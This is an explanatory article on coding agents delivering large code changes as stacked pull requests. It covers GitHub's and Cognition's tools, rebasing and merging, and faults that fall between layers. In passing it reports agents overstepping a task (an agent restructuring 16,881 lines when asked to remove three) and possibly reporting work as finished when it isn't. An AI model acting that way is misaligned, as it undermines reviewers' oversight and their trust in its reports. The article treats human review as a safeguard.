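# Splitting large agent-written code changes into small stacked diffs

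## What stacked diffs are and why coding agents are asked for them

Stacked diffs split a large code change into an ordered series of small changes. Each one builds on the one below it, and reviewers read and approve each separately. Programmers at some large software companies and open-source projects have worked this way for years. More recently, they have begun to ask the same of coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task in plain words, edit a project's files and run its tests. An agent can write several thousand lines before anyone reads any of them, and it often submits them as a single patch.

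### The parts of a stack

Suppose a shop wants to let customers keep wish lists on its website. The database needs a new table to hold the lists, which changes its schema (the layout of its tables). The server needs an interface, a set of requests that other code can use to read a list or add to it. The customer needs a screen that shows the list. The screen can't work without the interface, which can't work without the table.

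A programmer starts with the table. The lines this adds to and removes from the existing code are the *diff*. A diff usually contains several *hunks*, which *AtomicCommitBench* (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026) defines as maximal contiguous blocks of added and deleted lines. For example, ten new lines at the top of a file and one altered line at the bottom make two hunks. The programmer records the change, with a message explaining it, as a *commit*, which others can apply or revert as a unit. The programmer then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared code. This starts *continuous integration* (CI), the automatic builds and tests that run on every proposed change. Colleagues *review* the proposal by reading the diff, commenting on it, and approving or rejecting it.

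If the table, the interface and the screen all go into one pull request, the reviewer faces one long diff. In a *stack*, each of them has its own pull request, called a *layer*. As GitHub's documentation page *About stacked pull requests* explains, the bottom layer, here the table, asks to merge into the trunk, usually the project's main line of code. The interface asks to merge into the table's layer, and the screen into the interface's layer. Each pull request shows only what its own layer changes, so the reviewer of the screen does not have to scroll past the database code. Code that depends on other code must sit in the same layer as that code or a higher one. Several people can review the layers at the same time, but the layers merge from the bottom up.

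Now suppose the reviewer of the table wants a column renamed. The programmer wrote the interface and the screen on top of the old table, so someone has to *rebase* them (reapply them on top of the new version) and correct any line that still uses the old name. This is a nuisance with three layers and becomes substantial work with ten, and much of the software for stacking exists to automate it.

Merging in steps also creates *intermediate versions* of the code, which contain some layers but not all. One example is the shop's site with the table and the interface but no screen. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the Linux kernel's rules, which require the kernel to build and run properly after every patch in a series. Developers tracing a bug may need to test the code at any of those points. A version is *runnable* if it loads and starts.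 Runnable code isn't necessarily correct, since it can still fail its tests.

### Other ways to keep changes small

Small pull requests need stacking only when a later one depends on an earlier one. If the shop also wants a spelling mistake corrected and its photographs compressed, a programmer can open two pull requests against the main code and merge them in either order. If a reviewer objects to one, nobody has to rebase the other.

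InfoQ's *GitHub Targets Large Merge Problem with Stacked PRs* (2026) quotes a sceptic on the forum Hacker News who saw no use for stacks, because independent changes belong in separate pull requests and dependent changes make no sense reviewed apart. This seems too strong, since dependence in code mostly runs one way. A database specialist can judge whether the wish-list table will store its data safely without seeing the screen. But the sceptic is partly right, because whether the table stores the *right* data depends on what the interface and the screen will do with it. A reviewer who sees only the bottom layer has to guess or look at the layers above.

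A programmer can also keep everything in one pull request and divide it into several commits. The software engineer Sweers (2026) argues in *Stop Sending Tall PR Stacks* that even large pull requests are readable if programmers write small, logical commits and reviewers go through them one at a time. Sweers uses stacks too, but only as an exception, and with perhaps five pull requests at most. A stack of fifteen means fifteen times as many CI runs and reviews. Part of Sweers's complaint is about GitHub's website, which steers reviewers to an alphabetical list of all changed files and makes reading commit by commit awkward.

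Commits inside one pull request share its approval and normally land together. In a stack, different people can approve different layers, CI runs on each layer, and the table can merge while reviewers are still debating the screen. A layer may itself contain several commits. Lin and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues both study division into commits, so their results bear more directly on whether agents can divide work sensibly than on whether separate approvals are worth having.

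### From mailed patches to GitHub

The practice of submitting dependent changes for review is older than the websites where most programmers now review code. Linux developers mailed patches to one another in series, which *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) cites as an early form of the practice. Gerrit is a web-based review tool used by projects such as Android and OpenStack. When a developer uploads a change whose parent is still under review, Gerrit links the two. A series of changes linked this way is a stack, which Gerrit calls a relation chain.

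Facebook's version grew out of a review tool that Evan Priestley and Luke Shepard wrote in one night at a company hackathon in April or May 2007, when reviews there were still done by email. In *Phabricator Project History*, Priestley recalls taking over the tool in 2010, renaming it Differential, and releasing it publicly as part of Phabricator in late April of what must be 2011. The tool is therefore several years older than the workflows in InfoQ's April 2026 account, which says Meta and Google adopted them "nearly a decade ago". Priestley doesn't say when Facebook engineers began stacking diffs, so the practice may be newer than the tool.

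People who had grown used to stacking missed it on GitHub. In *Phabricator workflow vs. GitHub*, a message to a programming-language mailing list, Yang (2018) reported spending several days on tooling just to write stacked diffs and ship them to a project hosted there. Yang's tool ghstack does this job, as do the products of Graphite, a company founded by former Meta engineers. Without such tools, a team has to do the bookkeeping by hand. Gearflow's *Making a version of stacked diffs work for a GitHub org* describes an automatic reviewer that looked only at pull requests aimed at the main branch, so someone had to start the review of every other layer manually.

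GitHub then built stacks into its own site. The private preview began on 13 April 2026, according to InfoQ. GitHub announced the public preview on 30 July (*Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026) and general availability on 6 October (*Stacked pull requests generally available*, 2026).

For most of this history, authors stacked diffs largely to save their own time. Priestley built the Facebook tool out of frustration at waiting for reviews, and Belhouchette and colleagues describe relation chains as a way to continue dependent work before earlier changes merge. An agent loses little by waiting, but the attention of the person reviewing its code is scarce. So although human authors have long used stacks and seem happy with them, their experience is weaker evidence for agent-written stacks than it might look.

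### Why people now ask agents for stacks

Lin and colleagues describe how coding agents often finish a session by returning one patch that mixes new features, bug fixes, tests, configuration and *refactoring* (restructuring code without changing what it does). Practitioners describe much the same problem. Sellers (2026), in *Use Stacked Pull Requests to Make AI Code Review Managable*, writes that an agent may update a data model, write a database migration, modify an interface, change the screens, add tests and revise the documentation in one session. Even if the result builds, the reviewer still has to work out whether the design is appropriate, whether existing data will survive, and whether the agent changed anything it should have left alone.

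GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* gives an example in which an agent adds product search to a shopping assistant. The agent submits a single pull request of 1,721 changed lines, and the imagined reviewer puts off reading it. GitHub says agents work this way because they learned from code that people had delivered in the same way. This is plausible, but GitHub offers no evidence for it. In *Small Batches Still Matter When Agents Write The Code*, Anastasov gives the simpler explanation that agents never tire and keep going until the feature looks complete. Anastasov had just spoken to a team that tried to cap pull requests at 500 lines and kept failing. Anastasov adds that some people worked this way before AI, spending weeks on a branch before asking anyone to look at it.

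It is less clear that agents are messier than people. Programmers call a change *tangled* when it mixes several purposes. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example, in which an agent asked to remove three lines of dead code restructured 16,881 lines across 89 files. Yet of the 3,691 agent-written patches the paper examined for a set of 128 Java issues, only 21.43% mixed in refactoring, compared with 36.72% of the human-written patches for the same set. This suggests that agents' changes are not always more tangled, although the twelve models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, the study counted only refactoring, and each task was a single issue rather than a whole feature. Size is a safer reason to ask agents for stacks, since Jiang and colleagues note that agents' patches on another benchmark are twice the size of human ones.

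On teams that require human review, a person still has to approve all this code. By Google's own figure for April 2026, AI wrote three quarters of the company's new code, and engineers still had to review and approve it, as Jiang and colleagues note. The technology chief of TED, the conference organisation, told GitHub that AI had made its developers much more productive and its pull requests so large that reviewers were struggling. This is a customer's testimonial in a product announcement, so it calls for some caution, but it fits what people with nothing to sell report.

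Some developers were asking agents for stacked diffs before GitHub supported them. InfoQ mentions one, Joe Buza, who by February 2026 was telling agents to break features into stacked pull requests of under 200 lines, each making one logical change. From the private preview onward, GitHub supplied a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can follow to work with stacks. With it, the agent can either decide the layers before writing any code (*planning first*) or divide a finished patch into layers (*splitting afterwards*). The two methods require different work from the agent and can go wrong in different ways.

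The reviewer's approval is a human check on what the agent did, and often the last one before the code goes into use. It may also serve as training feedback, in which case approving a bad change without careful review trains the next model to treat such changes as acceptable.

### What the evidence has to settle

People stack diffs in the hope that reviewers will read small ones more carefully. GitHub's *Stack code changes in pull requests* warns that reviewers of large pull requests may skim, miss problems or put off the review. But GitHub's documentation also says that reviewing a change out of context from the rest of its stack can make the review worse.

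For example, suppose the wish-list table marks each list as public or private. The interface returns every list a customer has and relies on the screen to hide the private ones. The screen displays whatever the interface returns and relies on the interface to have removed them. Each diff looks reasonable alone, but together they show private lists to strangers. This is a *cross-layer fault*, one that arises from two or more layers together and is not visible in any one of them. A reviewer with the whole patch on one page might miss it too, but would at least have both halves in view.

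Splitting a change can introduce errors. An agent that splits a finished patch can put a hunk in the wrong layer, so that an intermediate version no longer starts, or lose a hunk, so that the layers no longer add up to the code it tested. Planning the layers first avoids some of these errors but requires the agent to choose boundaries before it knows what the code will look like. A person may also have to help with the planning, which takes up some of the attention that the stack saves in review. GitHub's tutorial tells its human readers to "decide the boundaries yourself", and Sellers wants a person to approve the plan before the agent modifies anything.

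Adoption figures cannot settle whether small layers improve reviewers' attention enough to outweigh the faults hidden between layers, the errors made in splitting and reassembling the change, and the extra planning. When GitHub released its stacking feature, it reported that repositories using stacks had seen a 9% increase in merged code compared with their peers. Those repositories chose to use stacks, so they may have already differed from the others. More importantly, the amount of merged code doesn't measure how carefully it was reviewed. Sellers argues that five lightly reviewed pull requests are no safer than one reviewed with care.

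## How an agent builds, revises and merges a stack

An agent that delivers its work as a stack has to assign every line to a layer. It can do this before writing the code, while writing it, or after finishing the whole patch. The most detailed descriptions of this process come from GitHub and from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Both companies are promoting a product, and they describe what their tools should do but give no measurements of how often the tools do it.

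### Three ways to make a stack

Git, the version-control software GitHub is built on, keeps each layer on its own *branch*, a named line of commits that starts where the branch below it ends. GitHub's `gh stack` program creates the branches, keeps them in order and opens a pull request for each. An agent gets its instructions from *gh-stack*, the skill GitHub wrote for this program. GitHub's *Roll out stacked pull requests to your organization* says the skill also works with other companies' agents, such as Claude Code and Codex. Much of the skill explains how to avoid the prompts that several commands normally show the user, because an agent that triggers one will hang. The agent therefore has to give each branch name in advance and let the program write the pull request titles. The program names a layer with several commits after its branch, so the title may not be informative unless the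 agent edits it afterwards.

One way to build a stack is to plan its layers before writing any code. In GitHub's *Stack AI-generated code in pull requests*, the developer asks the agent to propose layers for adding user logins, then to point out any layer that is too large or depends on one above it. The agent first builds only the bottom layer, which contains the data model and its database migration. The developer reviews this layer immediately, because its mistakes would carry into every later layer, and asks the agent to confirm that it contains nothing from later layers. The agent starts the next layer only after these checks. This method needs little software, but someone has to keep checking that each layer contains only what was planned for it. If a layer outgrows the plan, GitHub suggests asking the agent how to split it in two.

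Aviator, a developer tools company, ties the stack more closely to the plan. In its *Using Stacked PRs*, each step of a written plan becomes one pull request, and the substeps become commits within it. Whoever writes the plan therefore decides how the change is divided for review, whether or not the division is a good one.

An agent can also commit to the stack as it works, without first listing every layer. As GitHub describes it, the agent finishes one task, starts the next on top of it, and opens a pull request for each. It therefore needs a rule for when to start a new layer. Under the skill's instructions, it starts one when it moves from server code to user interface code, or from the main logic to tests or documentation. It also does so when the next changes need a different reviewer or the current layer is already big enough.

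While working on the screen, the agent may find that the interface lacks something the screen needs. Adding it on the spot is easy, but it puts server code into the screen's layer, where the person reviewing the interface never sees it. Under the skill's instructions, the agent should switch to the interface's branch, make the addition there, rebase the layers above and return to the screen's branch. The instructions also call for thinking through the dependencies before starting, so in practice this method overlaps with planning first.

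The skill's only example of splitting a change afterwards is an easy one. The agent has several new, uncommitted files. It commits those for the data model to the first branch, then adds a second branch and commits the interface's files there. This works if each file belongs to a single layer. But a file that lists every request a server accepts might contain hunks for three layers. The agent then has to write versions of the file that never existed while it was working and that nobody has run. The skill gives no instructions for this. Cognition's *Introducing Stacked PRs in Devin* (2026) invites customers to hand over a 4,000-line pull request they have been avoiding, but it doesn't explain how Devin decides where each hunk goes. Benchmarks such as those of Lin and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues are a better guide to how well agents do this.

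Cognition says most teams never took up stacking because people seldom know what shape a change will take until they are well into it, and splitting it then means redoing their own work. It argues that this rework is no burden for agents. That is a decent argument for letting agents split a change after writing it, but it also gives reason to doubt planning the split first, which Devin also does. Devin consults DeepWiki, an index of the project's modules and their dependencies, before writing anything. The index covers only existing code, so Devin still has to guess how large each new layer will be. Cognition has no figures on whether such planning is worth the effort.

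### GitHub's product-search example

GitHub demonstrates planning first with the shopping assistant whose product search arrived as one pull request of 1,721 lines. Before the feature, the assistant answered with random canned lines, and product data was scattered through the code. In the stacked version, agents rebuild the feature from a plan in four layers instead of the developer splitting the original patch. The example therefore shows how to avoid creating a giant pull request, although GitHub presents it as turning one into a stack.

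| Layer | What it adds | Who builds it | Questions for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Data | A product catalogue with sample data, and code to read it | Data-modelling agent | Does the code validate the data? Are its types right and its queries safe? |
| 2. Interface | A search request on the server | Back-end agent | Does it validate input? Will the format of the answers stay stable? Does it deal with errors and empty results, or pass them on? |
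| 3. Chat | Answers drawn from real products | Front-end agent | Does every answer come from a real search result? What if the search fails or finds nothing? |
| 4. Screen | Product cards with links | Front-end agent | Does every link lead to a real product? Does the screen cope with loading, errors and empty results? |

The same agent builds the top two layers, but GitHub separates them so that the person responsible for the screen does not have to check how data reaches the chat. However, empty results come up in the questions for three of the four layers, so each reviewer could be satisfied with how one layer handles them even though nobody has followed an empty result from the server to the screen.

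The developer first chooses the trunk, because the rules for every layer depend on it. The first agent creates a branch, writes the catalogue and runs the checks. It commits the layer if they pass and tries again if they don't. The second agent's branch starts from the finished catalogue, and the developer also tries the search by hand at this layer. The front-end agent tests its layers in a browser. Then one command uploads the four branches and another opens the pull requests.

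CI now runs on each layer. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, the required checks and reviews apply to every layer as if it targeted the trunk directly. In a chain of ordinary pull requests, such rules often apply only to the bottom one. Each layer's branch contains everything below it, so the checks on the chat layer test the catalogue, interface and chat together.

GitHub tells reviewers to read the stack from the top down but review it from the bottom up. The reviewer first reads the screen layer to learn that the stack is meant to produce product cards, then reviews the catalogue, the interface and so on in order. A map on each pull request links to the others. If the layers are tightly connected, GitHub's tutorial recommends requesting reviews of the bottom one first, so that corrections can be applied to the layers above before the next review. Otherwise, a reviewer may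 approve the chat layer before the catalogue it depends on changes.

### A fix at the bottom

In the example, GitHub's automatic reviewer finds two faults in the catalogue, and the human reviewer agrees that they need fixing. The data-modelling agent corrects them, tests the result and uploads it. The upper three layers are still based on the old catalogue, so GitHub reports that the branches have diverged and blocks the merge until someone rebases them.

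Suppose the four layers consist of one commit each: A, B, C and D. The top branch contains all four in that order. The fix adds a new commit, X, to the bottom branch, which now contains A and X, while the second still contains A and B. A *cascading rebase* reapplies B on top of X, giving A, X, B, then reapplies C on top of that, and finally D. Git records B, C and D as new commits even if none of their lines change, so the program has to overwrite the old branches on GitHub. By default it updates all of them or none. The checks then run again.

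GitHub's website has a button for rebasing a stack. The rebase runs on GitHub's servers, which record whoever clicked the button as the committer and leave the new commits unsigned. A signature is a cryptographic mark that lets others verify who made a commit. Some projects refuse commits without one, so using the button there can leave the stack unable to merge. GitHub's *Managing stacked pull requests* warns about this and recommends running `gh stack rebase` on one's own machine, where Git applies the user's signing settings, and then `gh stack push`.

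A second trap is that `gh stack sync` may not rebase the branches above a fix. GitHub's example ends with this command and describes it as rebasing all of them, but according to GitHub's newer *Stacked pull requests CLI commands*, `sync` rebases the layers only if the trunk has moved. After fixing a lower layer, an agent would do better to run the rebase command explicitly. If it doesn't, the agent may report that it has finished when it hasn't, though GitHub should still refuse to merge the stack because the layers no longer follow on from one another.

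### The merge

A layer can merge only if it and every layer below it have the required approvals and passing checks, and if each branch is still based on the one beneath. Merging a middle layer also merges those below it, according to GitHub's *Merging stacked pull requests*. Merging the interface in the product-search stack would therefore add the catalogue and the interface to the trunk. The chat and screen pull requests would stay open, and GitHub would rebase them and retarget the chat's pull request to the trunk. This automatic rebase presumably runs on GitHub's servers too, so projects that require signatures should check whether the rebased commits are signed.

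Many teams *squash* each pull request into one new commit as it merges, which complicates the remaining layers. If the catalogue and interface merge this way, the trunk holds S1, which combines A and X, and S2, which replaces B. The chat's branch still contains A, X and B. An ordinary rebase might try to apply these again to code that already includes them, and report false conflicts. The remedy in GitHub's *FAQ* is to reapply only the commits after B on top of S2. The top branch then contains S1, S2, C and D, in that order.

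GitHub's documentation has been inconsistent about how much of the merging to automate. The tutorial on AI-generated code recommends *auto-merge*, which merges a pull request as soon as it meets the requirements, but the page on merging rules out auto-merge for stacks. A GitHub tutorial from August 2026 recommends only a *merge queue*, which tests approved changes in order against the latest trunk before merging them.

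An agent may be able to start the merge itself. The newer command reference includes `gh stack merge`, which has an option to skip confirmation but cannot bypass required reviews and checks. According to version 0.0.5 of the skill, merging from the command line isn't possible and agents should send the user to a browser. Whether a person or the agent starts the merge may therefore depend on which version of the instructions the agent has, so a team that cares about this should set its own rule.

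### Devin's authentication example

GitHub doesn't give the sizes of its four layers. Cognition gives sizes for its own example, in which Devin adds logins, password resets, account settings and teams to an application. The figures describe what Cognition calls one change, both as a single pull request and as a stack of five.

| Layer | Files | Lines added | Lines removed | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
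| 1. Logins, sessions and protected pages | 19 | 585 | 52 | 637 |
| 2. Password reset, email verification, rate limits, audit log | 16 | 498 | 2 | 500 |
| 3. Account settings | 8 | 393 | 1 | 394 |
| 4. Teams, invitations and shared notes | 14 | 636 | 12 | 648 |
| 5. Developer setup and test suite | 7 | 774 | 7 | 781 |
| All five layers | 64 | 2,886 | 74 | 2,960 |
| Single pull request | 47 | 2,881 | 61 | 2,942 |

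These layers are much smaller than the whole change but still large. Keeping each one within Joe Buza's limit of 200 lines would require at least 15 layers. Alan West, a developer quoted by InfoQ, considers three or four practical before the work of tracking dependencies outweighs the benefit to reviewers. A team splitting a change this big therefore has to exceed at least one of these limits.

The file counts for the stack's layers add up to 64, compared with 47 for the single pull request, because some files appear in several layers. If the stack touches the same 47 files, between five and 17 of them appear in more than one layer. A later layer may change a file that a reviewer approved in the first, and if someone else reviews that later layer, neither reviewer may ever read the finished file in full. Still, the later layers seem to add to these files more than they rewrite them. If they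 had replaced many lines from earlier layers, the stack would remove far more lines than the single pull request, but the difference is only 13.

The totals also show that the two versions differ. The single pull request makes the project 2,820 lines longer (2,881 added minus 61 removed), and the stack makes it 2,812 lines longer. If both had started and ended with the same code, these numbers would match, however Devin had divided the work. Cognition doesn't explain the difference. It may come from two separate runs of the agent or from a correction made during the split, and eight lines in nearly 3,000 may be harmless. But anyone who splits a finished patch should compare the top of the stack with the original to catch differences like this one.

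The position of the tests is a bigger concern. They are in the fifth layer, which is also the largest. Cognition's summary doesn't make clear whether the earlier layers have their own tests. If they don't, the person reviewing password resets has to judge the code without seeing how anyone tested it, and a passing CI run on that layer would show mainly that the new code hadn't broken existing code. If the tests in the fifth layer expose a fault in the first, the agent has to fix the first layer and rebase everything above it, possibly after reviewers have approved the whole stack.

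Like Cognition, GitHub puts both unit tests (tests of individual parts) and integration tests (tests of parts working together) in the top layer in its tutorial on AI-generated code. GitHub's skill has a better arrangement. In its worked example, the agent commits the tests for the login code to the same layer as that code. In another of its examples, the top layer holds tests that exercise the whole stack, which couldn't run in a lower layer.

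Cognition says Devin creates a stack only when it has deliberately divided one piece of work into an ordered series that should land together, not whenever one branch builds on another. Devin submits a single pull request if a change can't be divided into steps that each make sense alone or, according to Cognition's *Stacked PRs*, if a customer asks for one. The rule is sensible, but Cognition gives no example of a change that Devin declined to split, so it's hard to know how strictly Devin applies it.

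### Errors in putting the stack back together

An agent can resolve a *conflict* wrongly during any rebase. A conflict arises when two changes touch the same lines and Git can't combine them automatically. The agent might keep the old version of a line that the reviewer had asked it to correct, and so undo the correction in a higher layer. The steps in GitHub's skill are to find the conflicting files, edit them, mark them as resolved and continue, but they don't include running the tests. The program also sets Git to record each resolution and reuse it in later rebases, which saves work but could repeat a mistake.

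GitHub's *Troubleshooting stacked pull requests* offers, as a safeguard, a command that abandons the rebase and restores every branch to its earlier state. This helps only if someone notices the problem in time. CI runs again once the agent uploads the result, and may catch what the agent missed. GitHub's tutorial also includes a prompt for the agent to check that the upper layers still work with the fix. This is worth doing even when Git reports no conflict, because a rebase can succeed even though a higher layer still calls a function that a lower one has renamed. Devin reruns CI after resolving a conflict and keeps a record of what it did. It asks a person only when it judges that the conflict involves a genuine decision.

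An approval can also become out of date when code in a lower layer changes. Suppose the interface for wish lists calls a function from the layer below that returns only public lists. A reviewer approves the interface, and then someone changes the function to return private lists as well, because the customer's own page needs them. The interface's diff hasn't changed, but the interface now shows private lists to strangers.

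According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an optional setting withdraws such approvals if the diff changes, or if the code the pull request branches from gains new changes after the review. Read literally, this covers the wish-list case, but GitHub's rules for stacks don't specify what happens to approvals in the layers above a fix. GitHub advises organisations to try their review rules on a small test stack, and this case would be a good one to include.

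With this setting, people may have to approve the same lines again. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* explains to customers of the software company Gearset why merging one pull request cancels the approvals on all the others. Graphite's *General recommendations* requires teams to turn the setting off, because Graphite's own rebasing might cancel approvals and stop the merge. The security foundation OpenSSF recommends turning it on. Its *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker or a careless developer could otherwise add new code between the approval and the merge.

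Graphite's *dismiss-stale-approvals* (2024) is a compromise: a small program that compares a pull request's diff before and after each update and cancels the approval only if the diff has changed. This would catch code slipped in after approval, or a badly resolved conflict that altered the layer's own lines. It would miss the wish-list fault, where the change is in the layer below. GitHub's stricter setting looks safer for agent-written stacks, where a single review comment can set off a rebase of everything above, even though it takes more of the reviewers' time.

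A stack may merge only in part. GitHub's command reference calls the merge "all-or-nothing", but the troubleshooting page describes merges that fail midway, for instance because of an unexpected conflict, and the FAQ contains both descriptions. After such a failure, the layers below the failed one stay in the trunk, while the failed layer and those above it stay open. A merge queue can also divide a large stack into groups that land at different times. A team should therefore assume that any intermediate version might end up in the trunk, at least for a while.

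A merge that stops partway often does no harm. A product catalogue that nothing uses yet can stay in the trunk for weeks. But if the catalogue's layer had also deleted the old product data, which the chat kept using until the third layer, a merge that stopped after the first layer would break the chat. GitHub's remedy is to fix the failed layer and merge the rest. It doesn't remove the lower layers that have already merged, so a team that wants them out has to revert them.

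The main protection is that each layer has to pass the trunk's checks before it can merge, so CI has already tested every intermediate version. GitHub points out that teams can save computing time by skipping expensive checks on some layers, but this can unintentionally weaken the protection, because the merge may stop at one of those layers. The checks are also only as good as the tests each layer contains. If the merge of Devin's stack stopped after the fourth layer, the trunk would have logins, password resets and teams, but not the test suite written for them.

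## How splitting could help reviewers, and which faults it could hide

Even a stack that rebases and merges without problems can be harder to review well than a single patch. Whether it is depends on how much reviewers gain from reading less at a time and how much they miss because the rest of the change is in other diffs.

### What reviewers gain

The simplest argument for splitting is that reviewers can hold only so much in mind. To judge a line of code, a reviewer has to remember what its variables contain, which functions call it and what those functions expect back. In a patch of 3,000 lines, that information may be 2,000 lines away. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli use the term *delocalized defect* for a fault that people can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several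 parts of the code. In their experiment with 50 participants, mostly professional developers, those with a larger working memory tended to find more of these faults (a correlation of 0.24) but no more of the others (−0.01). The link is modest, but it suggests that memory matters most when a fault involves separate parts of the code. A smaller diff should make such faults easier to find, as long as it contains all the parts involved.

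When a layer has one purpose, the reviewer has one question to answer. If the layer only renames a function, the reviewer checks whether the program still behaves as before, and a line that changes its behaviour stands out. If the layer adds a discount for returning customers, the reviewer checks whether the new behaviour is right. When one patch does both, the reviewer has to work out which change each line belongs to before judging it, and may mistake an altered condition for part of the renaming.

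Splitting also lets a team send each layer to the person who knows that part of the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies that suggest this is valuable. Thongtanunam and colleagues found that the share of reviewers without expertise in a module was strongly related to the defects found there after release. Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. Both studies are observational, so the first link may arise partly because difficult modules have few experts. Still, knowing the database probably helps a reviewer assess a migration.

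### What approving every layer leaves open

A reviewer's approval of one layer holds only if the layers above and below it do what the reviewer assumed. Five such approvals don't establish that those assumptions are correct. The layers of a stack are "independently verifiable changes", as Cognition describes them, only if each layer can do its job regardless of what the others contain.

Suppose the wish-list stack has grown to five layers. Here is the important code from three of them:

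```python
# Layer 1: storage
def load_list(db, list_id):
    """Return a wish list. Callers must check permissions."""
    return db.wish_lists.get(list_id)

# Layer 2: the wish-list page
def show_list(db, user, list_id):
    wish_list = load_list(db, list_id)
    if wish_list.private and wish_list.owner != user:
        raise Forbidden()
    return render(wish_list)

# Layer 4: download as a spreadsheet
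def export_list(db, user, list_id):
    if user is None:
        raise LoginRequired()
    return to_csv(load_list(db, list_id))
```

The first function fetches a list from the database and leaves permission checks to the code that calls it. The second shows a list on a page unless the list is private and belongs to someone else. The third lets a customer download a list. It checks that the customer has logged in but not whose list it is, so anyone with an account can download a stranger's private list by changing the list number in the request.

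Each diff looks correct on its own. Storage functions often leave permission checks to their callers, because background jobs such as backups have no user to check. A comment in layer 1 documents this, and the function's only caller at that point, in layer 2, follows it. The reviewer of layer 4 sees a login check followed by a call to a function with a harmless name. The comment that would reveal the fault is in layer 1, outside the diff, and the reviewer has no particular reason to open it. If `load_list` did check permissions, the same code in layer 4 would be correct, so even a careful reviewer can't tell from that diff alone whether there is a fault.

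The automatic checks would probably pass too. A natural test for the download is to log in as a list's owner and see whether the spreadsheet contains the right items, which it does.

Each layer can be described by what it assumes and what it guarantees. Layer 1 guarantees to return whichever list the caller asks for, and assumes that the caller handles permissions. Layer 4 assumes that `load_list` returns only what the user may see. Reviewing a layer can show that it keeps its guarantees if its assumptions hold. To conclude that the whole change is right, someone also has to check that the other layers meet those assumptions and that the guarantees together amount to what the shop wanted. A team that assigns reviewers only by layer leaves both checks unassigned, because neither belongs to a single layer.

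Five layers have ten pairs that could interact in this way (5 × 4 ÷ 2). Fifteen layers, about the number Devin's authentication example would need to keep each layer within 200 lines, have 105 pairs. The layers in most pairs probably have little to do with each other. Arabat, Sayagh and Hassine (2025) found in *An ML-based Approach to Predicting Software Change Dependencies* that in the cloud-software project OpenStack, a change with declared dependencies typically depended on one other change, with a maximum of 76. People identified 51.08% of these dependencies only during review, after the code was written. Dependencies aren't faults, and the order of a stack already records many of them, but it doesn't record that layer 4 relies on a permission rule that layer 1 never enforced.

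Splitting lets a team send each layer to the right expert, but this also increases the danger. One person who reviews all five layers has at least read both `load_list` and `export_list`. If a database specialist takes layer 1 and a front-end developer takes layer 4, perhaps nobody has read both. A team that divides the review this way therefore has more need of someone who checks how the layers fit together.

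Other faults occur when every layer omits something the change needs. Suppose the shop has promised to delete customers' data when they close their accounts, but no layer deletes their wish lists. Each reviewer can reasonably assume that another layer does. In the developer survey *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), 21.8% of reviewers reported difficulty checking completeness, and 37.7% found it hard to assess the overall impact of a change across several files. The questions were about ordinary pull requests with several files, so keeping everything in one patch doesn't solve either problem.

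The permission fault is easy to fix in the design of the code. If `load_list` takes the user as an argument and does the check itself, a caller that leaves the user out fails at once, and the whole rule sits in layer 1, where one reviewer can judge it. Background jobs can use a separate function with a warning in its name. The number of cross-layer faults in a stack therefore depends partly on how much its functions leave to their callers, and on where the agent puts the boundaries.

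### A simple model of the trade-off

A little arithmetic shows how the gain and the loss compare. This is only an illustration. Let *q* be the share of faults that are cross-layer. When reviewers read the layers separately, they find a share *l* of the local faults and a smaller share *c* of the cross-layer ones. When they read the unsplit change, they find a share *u* of all faults. Splitting finds more if

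(1 − *q*) × *l* + *q* × *c* > *u*

Suppose reviewers of a stack find a fraction *l* = 0.5 of local faults and *c* = 0.2 of cross-layer faults, while reviewers of the unsplit change find *u* = 0.4 of all faults. If 20 of 100 faults are cross-layer, reviewers of the stack find 44 faults (40 local and four cross-layer), compared with 40 in the unsplit change. If 50 are cross-layer, reviewers of the stack find only 35. The two methods find the same number when *q*, the fraction of faults that are cross-layer, equals (*l* − *u*) ÷ (*l* − *c*). Here that is one third, so splitting helps reviewers find more faults only when *q* is lower.

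The threshold depends heavily on the inputs. It falls to one fifth if separate reviews find no cross-layer faults, and rises to one half if small layers raise the local detection rate to 0.6.

The model counts all faults equally, so it overstates the benefit of splitting if cross-layer faults do more harm. Suppose only one fault in ten is cross-layer, but each does five times the damage of a local one. Cross-layer faults then cause 5/14 of the total damage, or about 36%. In that case, reviewers of the split change would find more faults than reviewers of the unsplit change, but the faults they found would account for slightly less of the total damage.

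Researchers have measured some of these inputs, but not in quite the right setting. Baum and colleagues gave people one small change and two larger ones to review. When delocalized defects were excluded, participants found an average of 50% of the faults in the small change, and 35% and 41% in the larger ones. With those defects included, they found about 35% in each of the larger changes. These are the closest figures to *l* and *u*, and they make the invented values look reasonable. But the small change was a separate change with different faults, not a layer cut from a larger one, and everyone reviewed it first, when they were presumably less tired. The experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* addresses splitting more directly.

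The experiment by Baum and colleagues can't be used to estimate *c*, because both halves of every delocalized defect were in the same review. It can't be used to estimate *q* either, for two reasons. Six of its 22 faults were delocalized, but the researchers had planted most of the 22, so this is weak evidence of how often such faults occur in real code. Also, a delocalized defect becomes a cross-layer fault only if a boundary between diffs separates its halves. A good split may keep both halves together in a smaller diff, where reviewers have the best chance of finding them.

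Some indirect evidence suggests that reviewers can be shown too little of a change at once. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file in *Does Order Matter?*. Files from pull requests of around ten files were the least likely to need a bug fix later, while files from pull requests of two or three files, or of 20 or more, were more likely to need one. They suggest that very small pull requests may not give reviewers enough context. This is weak support for the worry about stacks. Teams may use tiny pull requests to patch code that was already troublesome, and the study's measure of latent bugs is broad enough to include more than half of all the files. The study also doesn't identify which small pull requests belonged to a stack.

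So nobody can yet put measured values into the inequality. A better experiment would plant cross-layer faults in one change, give it to some reviewers as a stack and to others as a single patch, and record which faults each group finds and how long it takes.

### Judging a whole by judging its parts

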